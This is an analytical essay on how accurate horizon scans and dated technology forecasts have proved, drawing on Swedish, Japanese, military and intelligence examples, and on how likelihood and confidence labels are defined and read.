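England's National Horizon Scanning Centre, a forerunner of the Innovation Observatory, searched for new drugs and then filtered out those that seemed unlikely to matter to the health service or its patients. In *Analyzing 10 years of early awareness and alert activity*, Packer, Fung and Stevens (2012) set out to measure the accuracy of both steps. As a stand-in for the drugs likely to be significant, they used databases of emerging technologies belonging to the centre's users and to its partners in other countries. They treated a drug that appeared in one of these databases but not in the centre's records as a possible miss.

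This is a much better test than reviewing the centre's own publications, but it has two weaknesses. Scanning agencies read many of the same journals and talk to the same companies, so a drug that the centre overlooked may also be missing from its partners' databases. The databases also record what other people expected to be important, so two agencies that share a mistaken belief about a drug will agree.

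Sweden's national system for scanning forthcoming medicines, which began in 2010, can be checked against what the country actually spent on each medicine. The system keeps a database of forthcoming medicines and writes early reports on those it considers most important. From 2010 to 2015, the European Medicines Agency dealt with 253 new medicines of the kinds the system covers, excluding vaccines and generics. The system had identified all 253 and had written reports on 71. A medicine counted as having a large economic impact if its Swedish sales in its second year on the market exceeded €4 million, about 0.1% of the country's annual spending on medicines.

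| | Sales above €4 million | Sales of €4 million or less | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early report written | 16 | 55 | 71 |
| No early report | 5 | 177 | 182 |
| Total | 21 | 232 | 253 |

The scanners wrote reports on 16 of the 21 expensive medicines, or 76%. Picking 71 medicines at random would be expected to catch about six. The scanners had also noticed the other five expensive medicines, but chose not to report on them because similar medicines had already been covered or were already on sale. For example, they wrote about the hepatitis C drug Sovaldi and then skipped two later drugs for the same disease.

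Of the 71 reports, 16 (23%) concerned a medicine that became expensive, while 3% of medicines without a report became expensive. The 23% figure understates the value of the reports, because the scanners also choose medicines for other reasons, such as safety concerns, a new way of treating a disease or likely media interest. A report may also have reduced a medicine's sales by persuading health authorities not to recommend it, in which case a useful warning would appear in the table as a false alarm.

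The result depends somewhat on the €4 million threshold. With a lower threshold, the share of expensive medicines that had a report fell to 65%. The reports also came late. Half appeared less than 87 days before the medicine was authorised, which gives a hospital little time to train staff or find money.

The Swedish scanners could notice every medicine because companies have to apply to a regulator before they can sell one. The applications form a complete public list of what is coming, and scanners can follow most of the medicines through years of clinical trials beforehand. Conservation scanners have no such list of new threats to wildlife, so an auditor can't say how many there were in a given decade.

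Other health agencies have begun similar checks for technologies that aren't medicines. *RedETS Horizon Scanning* (Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues, 2025) examines how accurately Spain's network identified disruptive technologies between 2016 and 2023. Singapore's agency identified 1,703 medical technologies from 2020 to 2023, and *Scanning The Right Horizons* (Ng, Ju and colleagues, 2025) compares the ones it assessed in depth with ten trends that a Canadian agency chose in 2022. This comparison can show where the two agencies' priorities differ, but not which agency was right, because the Canadian list is itself a set of expectations.

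### Whether new drugs arrive on time

A health service needs to know when a drug will arrive as well as whether it will. The English scanners got their dates from the drug companies, which presumably know their own products best. *Accuracy of pharmaceutical company licensing predictions* (Doos, Ward and colleagues, 2016) compared these dates with the actual licensing dates. Between 2009 and 2013 the European Medicines Agency authorised 194 new drugs and new uses of existing drugs, and the scanners had recorded a company prediction for 123 of them. Doos and colleagues counted a prediction as accurate if it was within a month of the actual date.

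By this standard, companies correctly predicted 44% of their licence application dates and 24% of their licence approval dates. Companies partly control when they apply, but the regulator decides when to grant the licence and may ask for more information first. Companies predicted both dates for 80 drugs and got both right for only nine.

More than half of the predicted licensing dates were too early, and far fewer were too late. When the prediction for a new drug was too early, the licence came ten months late on average, and in the most extreme case more than six years after the company had expected it.

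The evidence that predictions improve as the licence date approaches is weaker than the study's summary suggests. The summary states that almost two-thirds of the predictions made within two years of the licence were accurate, but the detailed results show that almost two-thirds of the accurate predictions came from those two years. Of the 63 predictions made in that period, 17 (27%) were accurate, compared with nine of the 45 made earlier (20%). With so few cases, the difference could easily be due to chance. Early predictions did tend to miss by more months, but this relationship became much weaker when Doos and colleagues left out three drugs with predictions more than five years old.

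The figures also somewhat overstate the companies' accuracy, because the study covers only drugs that received a licence. It leaves out drugs that companies expected to sell but that failed in trials or that the regulator rejected. A planner with a list of expected drugs doesn't know which ones will drop out, so the chance that a given drug on the list arrives within a month of its predicted date must be lower than 24%.

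The one-month standard is strict, and many users could accept an error of six months. Doos and colleagues concluded that the English scanners struck a reasonable compromise between early warning and accuracy by reporting about 15 to 20 months before launch. But a budget holder would be wise to treat a company's estimated launch date as close to the earliest plausible one.

### Following six forestry issues

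An organisation can also follow its issues as they develop, which saves it from having to reconstruct their history ten years later. The University of Houston's foresight programme and the US Forest Service tried this in a pilot described by Hines, Baldwin and colleagues (2021), in *Monitoring Emerging Issues*. Volunteers and students had been scanning for developments that might affect forests since 2016, and had saved more than 2,000 articles, videos and other items. The team chose six issues to follow:

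- genetic engineering in forests
- people moving to rural areas because of climate change
- the use of forests in health care
- sudden shifts in social attitudes to the climate
- high-tech wood products that replace materials such as steel and concrete
- "vertical forests", which are buildings covered in trees and other plants

The team sorted the issues by how soon each would need a decision: within five years, in five to 15 years, or later. They then searched for new material using terms such as "forest bathing" and "wood skyscrapers", and collected 110 items. They reasoned that distant issues appear mainly in technical journals and niche blogs, and that the mainstream media cover them as they come closer.

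The team itself estimated that none of the six issues had fully arrived after about five years, and Hines concluded that "change is a lot slower than we think". The use of forests in health care had moved furthest, from the most distant period to the edge of the nearest, mainly because of the popularity of forest bathing (spending time among trees for one's health). Vertical forests had hardly moved.

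The six issues are weak evidence of how often scanned issues develop, because the team picked them by looking through the collection for common themes. An issue that attracted a few articles in 2016 and then faded had little chance of being selected, so the pilot probably makes the scan look more successful than it was.

The number of articles was also a poor guide to progress. The team found 15 items on vertical forests and 14 on genetics, yet judged that genetics had advanced much further and suspected that vertical forests had good publicity. In an earlier trial, the team traced the history of the wood issue and found three relevant items from 2015, 14 from 2016 and 27 from 2019. Part of this increase may only reflect the start of the scanning system in 2016, when people began to collect articles. Hines and colleagues acknowledge other problems, including that the student scanners changed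 every semester and that pandemic news crowded out other subjects in early 2020.

The pilot is more useful for explaining why audits are so rare. Futurists have recommended this kind of tracking for decades, but Hines says their clients would not pay for it. In a later post, Hines writes that attempts to combine scanning with monitoring have "mostly … failed". After a team identifies a batch of issues, it moves on to the next batch or its members return to their regular jobs, and an issue that isn't yet ready for action "simply falls off the map".

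### Government foresight units and risk registers

The same thing seems to happen in government. Policy Horizons Canada, Britain's Government Office for Science and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre have all published scans or guidance on scanning, but none appears to have published a count of how many items in an old scan happened. They may have done this privately, and their scans may be accurate, but outsiders can't cite a track record as a reason to trust them.

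Policy Horizons Canada could produce one fairly easily from its survey of possible disruptions, since some of the suggested dates were only a few years away. It would first have to turn its descriptions into checkable events.

National risk registers are official lists of possible emergencies, such as floods, pandemics and terrorist attacks. They usually rate each one for likelihood and impact, which should make them easier to score than most scans, but most of the events are rare. If a government gives a disaster a 2% chance each year, ten years without that disaster would barely help to show whether 2% was right.

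An auditor can get round this by pooling the risks. Suppose a register contains 50 independent risks and gives each a 2% chance per year. If the ratings are accurate, about five of the events should happen over five years. If ten happened, the ratings would probably be too low, since there would be only about a 3% chance of ten or more events if they were accurate. In practice, the auditor would have to allow for risks that occur together, such as floods and power cuts caused by the same storm. No government appears to have published such a check.

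COVID-19 shows how much the result would depend on the grading rules. Britain's National Risk Register of 2017 had separate entries for pandemic influenza and for other new infectious diseases. Officials thought an influenza pandemic could kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people in Britain, but that another new disease might kill up to 100. COVID-19, which is not influenza, killed more than 200,000. A lenient grader could say officials foresaw a deadly pandemic and got the death toll roughly right, while a strict grader would use the entry for new diseases, where the estimate was about 2,000 times too low. The difference matters because a country that prepares for influenza may stock the wrong drugs and make the wrong assumptions about how the disease spreads.

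### What to expect from a new list

The conservation review is the best available guide to what to expect from a broad list of issues without dates, and it suggests that about a third will have become important after ten years. A cautious estimate would be somewhat lower, because the panel graded itself and organisations with poor records have little reason to publish them. Firetail found a similar mixture when it graded its own old scans. A few signals had become defining trends, it had underestimated several, and one or two had faded or reversed.

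Anyone who checks a ten-year horizon scan after one or two years will probably find that little has happened, but they can judge hardly anything about its quality from that. For the same reason, the scan will be little help to a reader who has to plan for next year.

Nobody knows how many important developments a broad scan will miss. We can't estimate the number from the Swedish result, because that result comes from a field where every new product must pass through the same regulator. Technology policy is partly like that. Bills and formal consultations follow a public procedure, so a careful scanner can find nearly all of them early and then only has to judge which will matter. Court rulings, scandals and sudden executive orders come with much less notice. A thorough scan of legislation may therefore miss the events that change policy most abruptly, and its readers should keep some time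 and money in reserve for unlisted developments.

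## How dated technology forecasts have turned out

A forecast that a technology will exist by a given year is easier to check than most items in a horizon scan. Researchers have graded several large collections of such forecasts, with widely different results. In one collection, 14% of the long-range forecasts succeeded, while in another the average score was 76%. Much of the gap comes from differences in what the graders counted as a success.

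### The right year, or any year up to it

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) counted a forecast as successful if the event happened close enough to the predicted year. The margin was 30% of the forecast's length in either direction, so a ten-year forecast succeeded if the event came between 7 and 13 years after the forecast was made. About 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of longer ones. The sample contained 310 forecasts, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

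Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, checked whether the military technologies forecast in the 1990s for 2020 existed yet. A technology that had arrived 15 years early counted as a full success. The average score was 0.76 out of 1.

Suppose that someone in 1995 forecast a technology for 2020. The 30% allowance is 7.5 years, so the two rules give these results:

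| When the technology arrives | Close to the predicted date | In existence by 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Failure | Success |
| 2018 | Success | Success |
| 2024 | Success | Failure |
| Never | Failure | Failure |

Forecasts can score badly in the middle column and well in the last one if many technologies arrive well before their predicted dates, so 14% and 76% don't contradict each other. A government deciding whether an enemy might have a weapon by 2040 needs the existence test, while a hospital choosing which year to replace its scanners needs the date test.

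The rule probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied the 30% allowance to forecasts from reports published between 1964 and 2000 on technology, population, the economy and other subjects. Of the 423 forecasts in the statistical analysis, 236 (56%) predicted events that had happened at some point, but only 152 (36%) predicted events that had happened close enough to the forecast date. Requiring accurate timing lowered the success rate by about 20 percentage points, far less than the 62-point gap between 14% and 76%. The rest of that gap must come from differences in the forecasts and in how generously people graded them.

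### Eighty-one forecasts of military technology

Kott and Perconti, who both worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, extracted 81 statements from five sources: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, the findings of an Army planning project, and a 1991 adventure novel by Ralph Peters, an Army intelligence officer. One statement was that robotic ground vehicles would serve as scouts, and another was that swarms of armed drones would destroy targets on the ground.

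The forecasts were changed in two ways before they were graded. Statements too vague to assess, such as "growing role of information", were dropped, so the results apply only to the more specific claims in these works. Caveats were also removed. If a forecaster wrote that a technology might be available by 2020 given enough progress in some line of research, the assessors graded the claim that it would be available by then. This made the forecasters look more certain than they were and removed any evidence of which forecasts they trusted most. O'Hanlon, who contributed to 33 of the 81 statements, had discussed his uncertainties at length.

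Ten senior civilian Army scientists graded the statements independently, each in fields they knew. Every statement received at least four grades, 637 in total. A forecast counted as entirely true if, by 2020, a finished system had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally, in any technologically advanced country. An army did not need to have bought it in quantity. Assessors could also give partial credit of about 0.25 for "somewhat true", 0.5 for "half true" and about 0.75 for "mostly true".

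They didn't always agree. Of the eight who graded a forecast that a tank, gun or mortar would operate unmanned, six called it entirely true, one gave it 0.7 and one gave it zero. Kott and Perconti resolved such differences by choosing the prevailing grade, with extra weight for the assessors who knew the subject best. They then calculated the overall accuracy in three ways:

| Grading rule | Result for the same 81 forecasts |
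|---|---|
| Average grade, including partial credit | 0.76 |
| Share graded at least half true | 0.81 (66 forecasts) |
| Share that pointed to a promising direction for research | 0.89 (72 forecasts) |

The last rule is very lenient. A forecast passes if its field has advanced significantly and still attracts research money, so a 1970s forecast of commercial fusion power by 2000 would probably pass today. The share under the middle rule includes seven forecasts that received exactly half marks, and it falls to 73% without them.

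The paper came out in 2018, so the assessors graded forecasts for 2020 before the deadline. This probably lowered the forecasters' scores a little, since a technology that arrived in 2019 would have counted as a miss.

A more serious gap in the study, which Kott and Perconti acknowledge, is that they didn't count misses. They think misses are as serious as false alarms, because a country could meet an enemy armed with a weapon it had never considered. A score of 0.76 therefore doesn't show that a list of future weapons is complete.

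### Japan's national surveys

Japan has the longest series of national technology forecasts. About every five years since 1971, its government has asked experts when particular developments will happen, using a Delphi survey, which questions them in repeated rounds. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) describes what became of the topics in the first five surveys, which had between 644 and 1,149 topics each. Twelve panels of experts marked every topic as fully realised, partially realised or not realised. They judged about 70% to be at least partially realised.

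The panels did not compare the predicted years with the actual ones, because it is often hard to say exactly when something was realised. A topic predicted for 1980 that came true in 2005 therefore counted as a success. But the fifth survey looked as far ahead as 2020 and the panels graded it around 2010, so some of the forecasts they marked as failures were not yet due.

The 70% also depends heavily on partial successes. The Institute for Future Engineering (未来工学研究所, 2011), in *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey*, compared the five surveys at the same age, about 20 years after each one:

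| Survey | Fully realised | Partially realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second (1977) | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third (1982) | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth (1987) | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth (1992) | 10% | 58% | 32% |

In the fifth survey, 10% of the forecasts were fully realised and 68% were at least partly realised. Quoting the 70% figure without mentioning partial realisation overstates how often the experts were fully right.

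The share of fully realised topics fell with every survey, but this doesn't prove that the experts got worse, because later surveys included more topics in basic science and different people did the grading. The figures for the first survey may also be too favourable. NISTEP's *The 5th Technology Forecast*, from the government institute that runs the surveys, reports that the graders checked only 530 of the 644 topics. They checked the topics predicted for the years before 1991 and, it appears, added only those later topics that had already come true. For a review of the fifth to seventh surveys, auditors also searched for published evidence on the topics rated as realised, according to the Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023). This should identify topics wrongly rated as realised, but not those wrongly rated as unrealised.

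The percentage of forecasts that came true doesn't measure how useful each one was to planners. The fifth survey included a forecast that by 2004 an international network of ISDN lines, a digital form of telephone connection, would reach almost every country. The panels marked this as unrealised because another technology had replaced ISDN. A planner who took the forecast as a sign that international data traffic would grow would still have been well prepared, but buying ISDN equipment would have wasted money.

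Experts who were right about an event could also be badly wrong about its date. Shortly before scientists announced Dolly the cloned sheep in February 1997, a survey predicted that livestock would be cloned from ordinary body cells in 2015. Yokoo attributes this to the Delphi method, which reports the middle of the group's answers and so can hide the views of a far-sighted minority. Yokoo and Koshiba, in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, found that repeating the questions made experts' answers converge, especially on timing. This convergence shows only that the experts agree, so a narrow range of dates isn't a sign of accuracy.

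### Information technology has done better

Forecasts about computing and communications have done better than others, and this is the best-supported pattern in these studies. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) examined 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in their 1967 book *The Year 2000* as very likely by the end of the century. Eight judges rated each forecast from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and those averaging 2 or better counted as accurate. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communications were accurate, against less than 50% in every other field. The judges gave some of their best ratings to the widespread use of computers in business and to satellite broadcasts received at home, and some of their worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

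Kott and Perconti found a similar split. The 38 forecasts in their study about sensors, electronic warfare and command systems averaged 0.87 for accuracy, while the 43 about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest. In Japan, forecasts about information technology were often fully realised, while those about transport and energy did poorly.

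Albright suggests that steady trends are the reason. By 1967 computers had been getting cheaper and more capable for years, so a forecaster could project the trend forward. If that is right, forecasts should be more accurate for any technology with a long and regular record of improvement, but they could lose that advantage when the trend breaks.

The size of the advantage is much less certain than its direction. Albright divided 100 forecasts among nine fields, which leaves only about 11 per field. Kott and Perconti seem to have formed their two groups after seeing the scores of seven smaller categories, which makes a difference look more statistically convincing than it is. Their lowest-scoring category, weapons fired at visible targets, scored 0.50, but its nine forecasts included two pairs that contradicted each other. In one pair, one source predicted an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft,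 and another predicted that no aircraft or ground vehicle would have one. At most one forecast in each pair could be right, so the category could not have scored much above 0.75.

Counting partial successes can also change how fields rank. It puts health care and the environment among the best fields for the Japanese panels. A very small study by Parente and Anderson-Parente, summarised by Kott and Perconti, also found fair results in health. It checked 18 forecasts from 1981 about mental health care, nine that something would happen and nine that something would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 (72%) had proved right. Tossing a coin for each forecast would do at least that well about 5% of the time.

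Economic forecasts did worst in Mullins's sample, with 17 of 91 succeeding, compared with 47 of 128 technology forecasts. Computing forecasts have a good record on what the machines could do, but that is no reason to expect similar accuracy about jobs, markets or regulation.

### Whether distant forecasts are worse

Mullins, who co-wrote Fye and colleagues' study, repeated the exercise with other documents and did not find the drop from 38% to 14% that had suggested forecasts become much less reliable after ten years. The success rate was 34% for forecasts of exactly ten years, 33% for those of 11 to 20 years, and 36% for longer ones. Only 47 forecasts were for exactly ten years, so the true rate for that group could easily be anywhere from about 20% to 50%. Even so, both rates for forecasts beyond ten years are more than twice the 14% in the earlier study.

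The choice of documents may explain the difference. Open Philanthropy, as it was then called, commissioned Mullins's study and picked reports partly for their analytical rigour. Many of the forecasts were also about population, which changes slowly. The Japanese surveys seem to support the earlier finding, because topics with early predicted dates came true more often, but they had also had more time to do so after those dates passed.

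The 30% allowance makes distant forecasts look better. It lets a two-year forecast be wrong by about seven months and a 20-year forecast by six years. Two sets of forecasts can have the same success rate even though the typical error in one is ten times as large. Readers who need a date correct to within a year have reason to trust distant forecasts much less than near ones, whatever their success rates under this rule.

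Forecast events come late more often than early when forecasts with no recorded date of realisation are included. Both studies report that early and late were equally likely, but this is misleading because lateness can be measured only for events that have happened. In Mullins's analysis, 187 of the 423 forecasts had no recorded date. A few of these predicted that something would stay the same, but most of the others presumably gave too early a date or were simply wrong. Lateness was also the more common error when drug companies predicted their own licensing dates. For technologies that do arrive, a rough guide to the size of the error is five years, the average error of the forecasts from numerical trends in Mullins's analysis.

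### Trends, experts and wording

Fye and colleagues found that quantitative methods, such as extending a numerical trend, beat qualitative ones. They also concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. The second study supported only the conclusion about timing. Numerical trends again did best of the methods with a reasonable sample, with a 48% success rate against 16% for expert opinion. Experts also did worse at predicting whether events would happen at all. Nineteen of their 58 forecasts had come true by the time of the study, compared with 52 of 78 from numerical trends.

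Even the advantage of numerical trends over expert judgment is uncertain. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND report, so the comparison may show only that this report was poor. The forecasts from numerical trends came mainly from three documents, whose success rates were 68%, 43% and 20%. Because these rates vary so much, the method used for a new forecast is a fairly weak guide to its accuracy.

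Mullins reports that all seven methods beat random guessing, which she puts at a 21% success rate, but expert opinion succeeded just 17% of the time. The statistical test checked only whether a method was clearly worse than guessing, so passing it doesn't show that a method was better. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study for Open Philanthropy, finds its model of random guessing unconvincing. He would rather compare forecasts with a poll of educated people taken at the time, or with a simple extension of past trends. Hardly any old forecasts allow this, so we can't tell how many of the successes were obvious in advance. The RAND report, for instance, predicted that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had appeared in 1942.

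Precise wording makes a forecast easier to grade, but there is little sign that it makes the forecast more likely to succeed. In Mullins's sample, the report with the 68% success rate was a NASA study of space technology. All of its forecasts needed some interpretation before anyone could grade them, and about four-fifths needed a moderate amount. Its high success rate may reflect good forecasting, generous interpretation or both.

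Even precisely worded forecasts can come partly true. The annual State of AI Report (2026) makes predictions about the AI industry that are meant to be checkable within about a year, each with a named event, a threshold and a deadline. The report graded its ten predictions from 2025 as two hits, five partial hits and three misses. That is a success rate of 20% if partial hits count as misses and 70% if they count as hits. Across the 59 predictions it has graded since 2018, its score is 53%, or 66% with partial credit. The grading rule therefore changes the result by 13 points, even though these predictions cover a year rather than decades.

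### How sure the forecasters were

Few of these forecasters gave a probability, so nobody can check whether their confidence was justified. Kahn and Wiener came closest, writing that for each of their 100 innovations one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely to arrive before 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. About 45% of the forecasts turned out to be accurate.

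Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, considers two readings of this. Kahn and Wiener may have expected 90–95% of the list to come true, in which case they were hugely overconfident. Or they may have meant that 90–95% of the items each had a good chance, perhaps 65–90%, which would make them less overconfident. He leans towards the first reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" possibilities, with odds as high as five to one in favour (83%), and the items on the main list should have been more likely than that.

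The grading was also fairly strict. An innovation that seven judges rated "Okay" and one rated "Not Yet" averaged 2.125 and failed. A more lenient rule would have narrowed the gap between confidence and results, though probably not closed it. Kahn and Wiener called the 100 innovations "very likely" but denied that their book tried to predict any particular aspect of the future. Because they gave no probability for each innovation, readers can still argue about how wrong they were.

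## What a confidence label claims and how readers take it

Intelligence agencies and climate scientists have tried to prevent disputes like the one over Kahn and Wiener's "very likely" by publishing the percentages their likelihood terms stand for. They also rate how well founded each judgement is, and readers easily confuse this rating with the likelihood.

### Two events that are both "likely"

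Suppose a company that runs delivery drones receives two warnings about the coming year. The first is that storms are likely to ground its fleet for at least a week. Storms that severe occurred in 28 of the past 40 years, or 70%. The second warning is that the government is likely to introduce a licence fee for drones. An adviser also puts the chance of this at 70%, after hearing about it from a single official who may have been describing a firm plan or just an idea.

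The two events are equally likely, but the company should have high confidence in the first estimate because it is based on forty years of records, and one more year would hardly change it. The company should have low confidence in the second estimate because a single phone call could change it substantially.

This difference can affect what the company does. Suppose that either event would cost it €1 million, and that it could avoid the loss by spending €400,000 on preparations. On these figures alone, it should prepare for both events, since each has a probability above 40%. But the finance ministry will publish its plans in a month. The adviser will raise the estimate to 95% if the plans include the fee and lower it to 20% if they don't. Since the estimate today is 70%, the adviser must think there is a two-in-three chance that the plans will include the fee (⅔ × 95% + ⅓ × 20% = 70%).

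If the company waits, it has a two-in-three chance of spending €400,000 on preparations. Otherwise it won't prepare, and will face a 20% chance of losing €1 million, which is an average loss of €200,000. The average cost of waiting is therefore about €333,000, or €67,000 less than preparing today. The company should wait for the ministry's plans unless the delay would cost more than €67,000. It will learn almost nothing new about storms in the next month, so it should start preparing for those now.

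### Official scales for likelihood

In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent traces his interest in the subject to a misunderstanding at the CIA. In March 1951, American analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Kent what odds they had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, whose staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

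Kent and a colleague first assigned numbers to 11 phrases, but cut the list to five after deciding that intelligence evidence could not support such fine distinctions. They reserved "possible" for events whose odds they could not estimate and banned modifiers such as "serious" and "distinct". Kent gave up hope of getting the agencies to adopt a fixed vocabulary.

US intelligence analysts now have to use the scale in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) also known as ICD 203. It gives two sets of seven probability terms, with a percentage range for each term. Britain's equivalent is the "probability yardstick" in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA). Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues' *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment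 Report* (2010) sets out a third scale, for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The table matches terms that sound alike.

| Term | Kent | US intelligence | UK intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost or virtually certain | 87–99% | 95–99% | 95% to under 100% | 99–100% |
| Very or highly likely | – | 80–95% | 80–90% | 90–100% |
| Likely or probable | 63–87% | 55–80% | 55–75% | 66–100% |
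| About even | 40–60% | 45–55% | – | 33–66% |
| Realistic possibility | – | – | 40% to under 50% | – |
| Unlikely | 20–40% | 20–45% | 25–35% | 0–33% |
| Very or highly unlikely | – | 5–20% | 10–20% | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance, or the nearest term | 2–12% | 1–5% | Above 0% to 5% | 0–1% |

American and British intelligence analysts would call an event with a 60% chance "likely", but in an IPCC climate report it would be "about as likely as not". An event with an 85% chance is "very likely" in an American intelligence report and only "likely" in an IPCC report. The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so "likely" includes events with a 99% chance. The British ranges have gaps between them, and no British term covers an even chance.

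These differences can affect what a reader should do. Suppose a city should prepare for any disruption with a probability of at least 5%. If American analysts call a disruption "very unlikely", the city should prepare, because their range for that term starts at 5%. If the IPCC calls it "very unlikely", the city can't tell whether to prepare, because the IPCC's range is 0% to 10%.

### What high, moderate and low confidence mean

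The National Intelligence Council's *Foreign Threats to the 2020 US Federal Elections* (2021) gives the fullest American definitions of confidence levels. High confidence means analysts have a sound argument and consistent, high-quality reports from several sources, with few gaps and little sign of deception. Moderate confidence means the information is credible and plausible, but not good enough or well enough corroborated for a higher rating. Low confidence means the information is fragmentary, dated or poorly corroborated, or its sources may be unreliable.

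The council adds that, for most topics, analysts should not claim high confidence in judgements about events several years away. By this standard, very few items in a ten-year horizon scan could have a "high confidence" label. An author who uses the label freely in such a scan either has a lower standard or uses "confidence" to mean likelihood.

British analysts also use three levels, based on the quality of the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and fast-changing the subject is. PHIA asks them to explain each rating and, where appropriate, how they could increase their confidence. IPCC authors have five levels, from "very low" to "very high", based on how strong the evidence is and how far it and the experts agree. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell them that confidence is not a probability, and let them omit a "high" or "very high" confidence level from a likelihood statement.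 A reader who sees only "likely" in an IPCC report can therefore assume that the evidence is good, but a reader of a think tank's list can't.

A confidence rating without a likelihood leaves out information readers need. The National Intelligence Council's *Iran* (2007) judged "with high confidence" that Iran had stopped its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, but gave no probability. Two years earlier, the same agencies had assessed with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. The council warned that high-confidence judgements can be wrong, but without a number, readers can't tell whether to expect errors in one in four of them or one in a hundred.

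The 2007 estimate also combined the two kinds of label, as when the council assessed "with low confidence" that Iran had "probably" imported some material usable in weapons. Analysts should already have allowed for weak evidence when they chose "probably", so a reader who lowers it to something like an even chance because of the low confidence is usually making a mistake. Kent describes a similar problem with "we believe it likely". If "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75%, multiplying them gives 56%, which the writer almost never intends.

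ODNI now forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. In the 2021 election report, the council judged that foreign cybercriminals had probably not been working for a government, and used a separate sentence to say that it had low confidence in this judgment.

This rule has not ended the confusion. Researchers at the National Intelligence University, which teaches US intelligence staff, pointed out in 2019 that the directive had never defined the confidence levels. All the agencies put most weight on the quality of their sources, but some also considered the difficulty of the question or the number of assumptions. Analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. The researchers also called it nonsensical to say that one country will "almost certainly" invade another and then express low confidence in that judgement. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2008) doubted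 that confidence levels are independent of likelihood.

### Three meanings of "confidence"

Whether "almost certainly" can go with "low confidence" depends on what confidence means. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, argue that the word covers at least three separate ideas:

- how reliable the available evidence is, and so how little the judgement depends on what the analyst already believed
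- how widely reasonable people could disagree about the probability
- how far new information could change the estimate in the time available

A doctor can tell a patient that she is very unlikely to have a rare disease, without any evidence about her, simply because so few people have it. In 2007, US intelligence officials found a nuclear reactor under construction at al-Kibar in Syria. Michael Hayden, then head of the CIA, similarly had no doubt that it was part of a weapons programme. But his analysts could not find the other facilities such a programme would need, so he told President George W. Bush that he had low confidence. Bush decided not to attack, because his policy required evidence of an imminent threat.

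An analyst can therefore be nearly certain and still report low confidence, if "low" refers to the evidence. The combination hardly makes sense if "low" means that the estimate will probably change a great deal, because an analyst's possible future estimates must average out to the present one. If the estimate is 95% today, there is at most a one-in-ten chance that new information will bring it down to 50%, even if the analyst becomes completely certain in all other cases. An estimate of 60%, by contrast, could have an even chance of falling to 20%. The university's researchers were right about one meaning of confidence and wrong about another, and readers can't tell from the word "low" which one an analyst means.

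Disagreement among experts can reveal a hidden assumption. During the search for Osama bin Laden, the head of the CIA team estimated a 95% chance that bin Laden was in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, while the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, estimated 60%. When President Obama asked why, Morell explained that the agency's mistakes about Iraqi weapons had made him wary of circumstantial evidence. Reporting only the average, about 78%, would have hidden the reason for the difference.

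The scope for new information matters most to someone deciding whether to wait. In the autumn of 2010, Obama asked officials to look for other ways to find out who lived in the Abbottabad compound. By the following spring they had run out of practical options, and every week of delay gave the occupants another chance to leave. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that the scope for new information was the only important part of the uncertainty that had changed, and that it decided the timing of the raid. In Syria, by contrast, the al-Kibar reactor was years away from producing material for a weapon, so the United States could keep studying it with little risk. Bush chose not to act there, even though analysts were surer about al-Kibar than they were about Abbottabad when Obama ordered the raid.

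Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether officials respond to these distinctions. They gave 223 national security professionals at the US National War College three invented decisions, including a hostage rescue. They randomly varied the probability and each kind of confidence given in the descriptions. The officials then rated, on a seven-point scale, how far they agreed that decision-makers should gather more information first.

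| | Analysts disagree substantially | Analysts largely agree |
|---|---|---|
| Further study could change the estimate | 5.32 | 5.19 |
| Further study is unlikely to change it | 5.01 | 4.31 |

As one would hope, the officials were more inclined to wait when there was more to learn. But disagreement among analysts had a clear effect only when further study was unlikely to change their minds. Friedman and Zeckhauser consider this sensible. It could also do harm, because kidnappers may move their hostages while officials wait for a consensus that further study won't produce.

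In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online made political forecasts and rated each one for all three kinds of confidence on five-point scales. The three ratings matched only 17% of the time, so a single label would usually have lost some information. Neither experiment tested whether separate ratings lead to better decisions.

British guidance partly separates the three. PHIA asks analysts to identify, where appropriate, the signs and sources of information that would change how uncertain they are. Scan authors could easily add a line such as "We will know much more when the committee votes in March."

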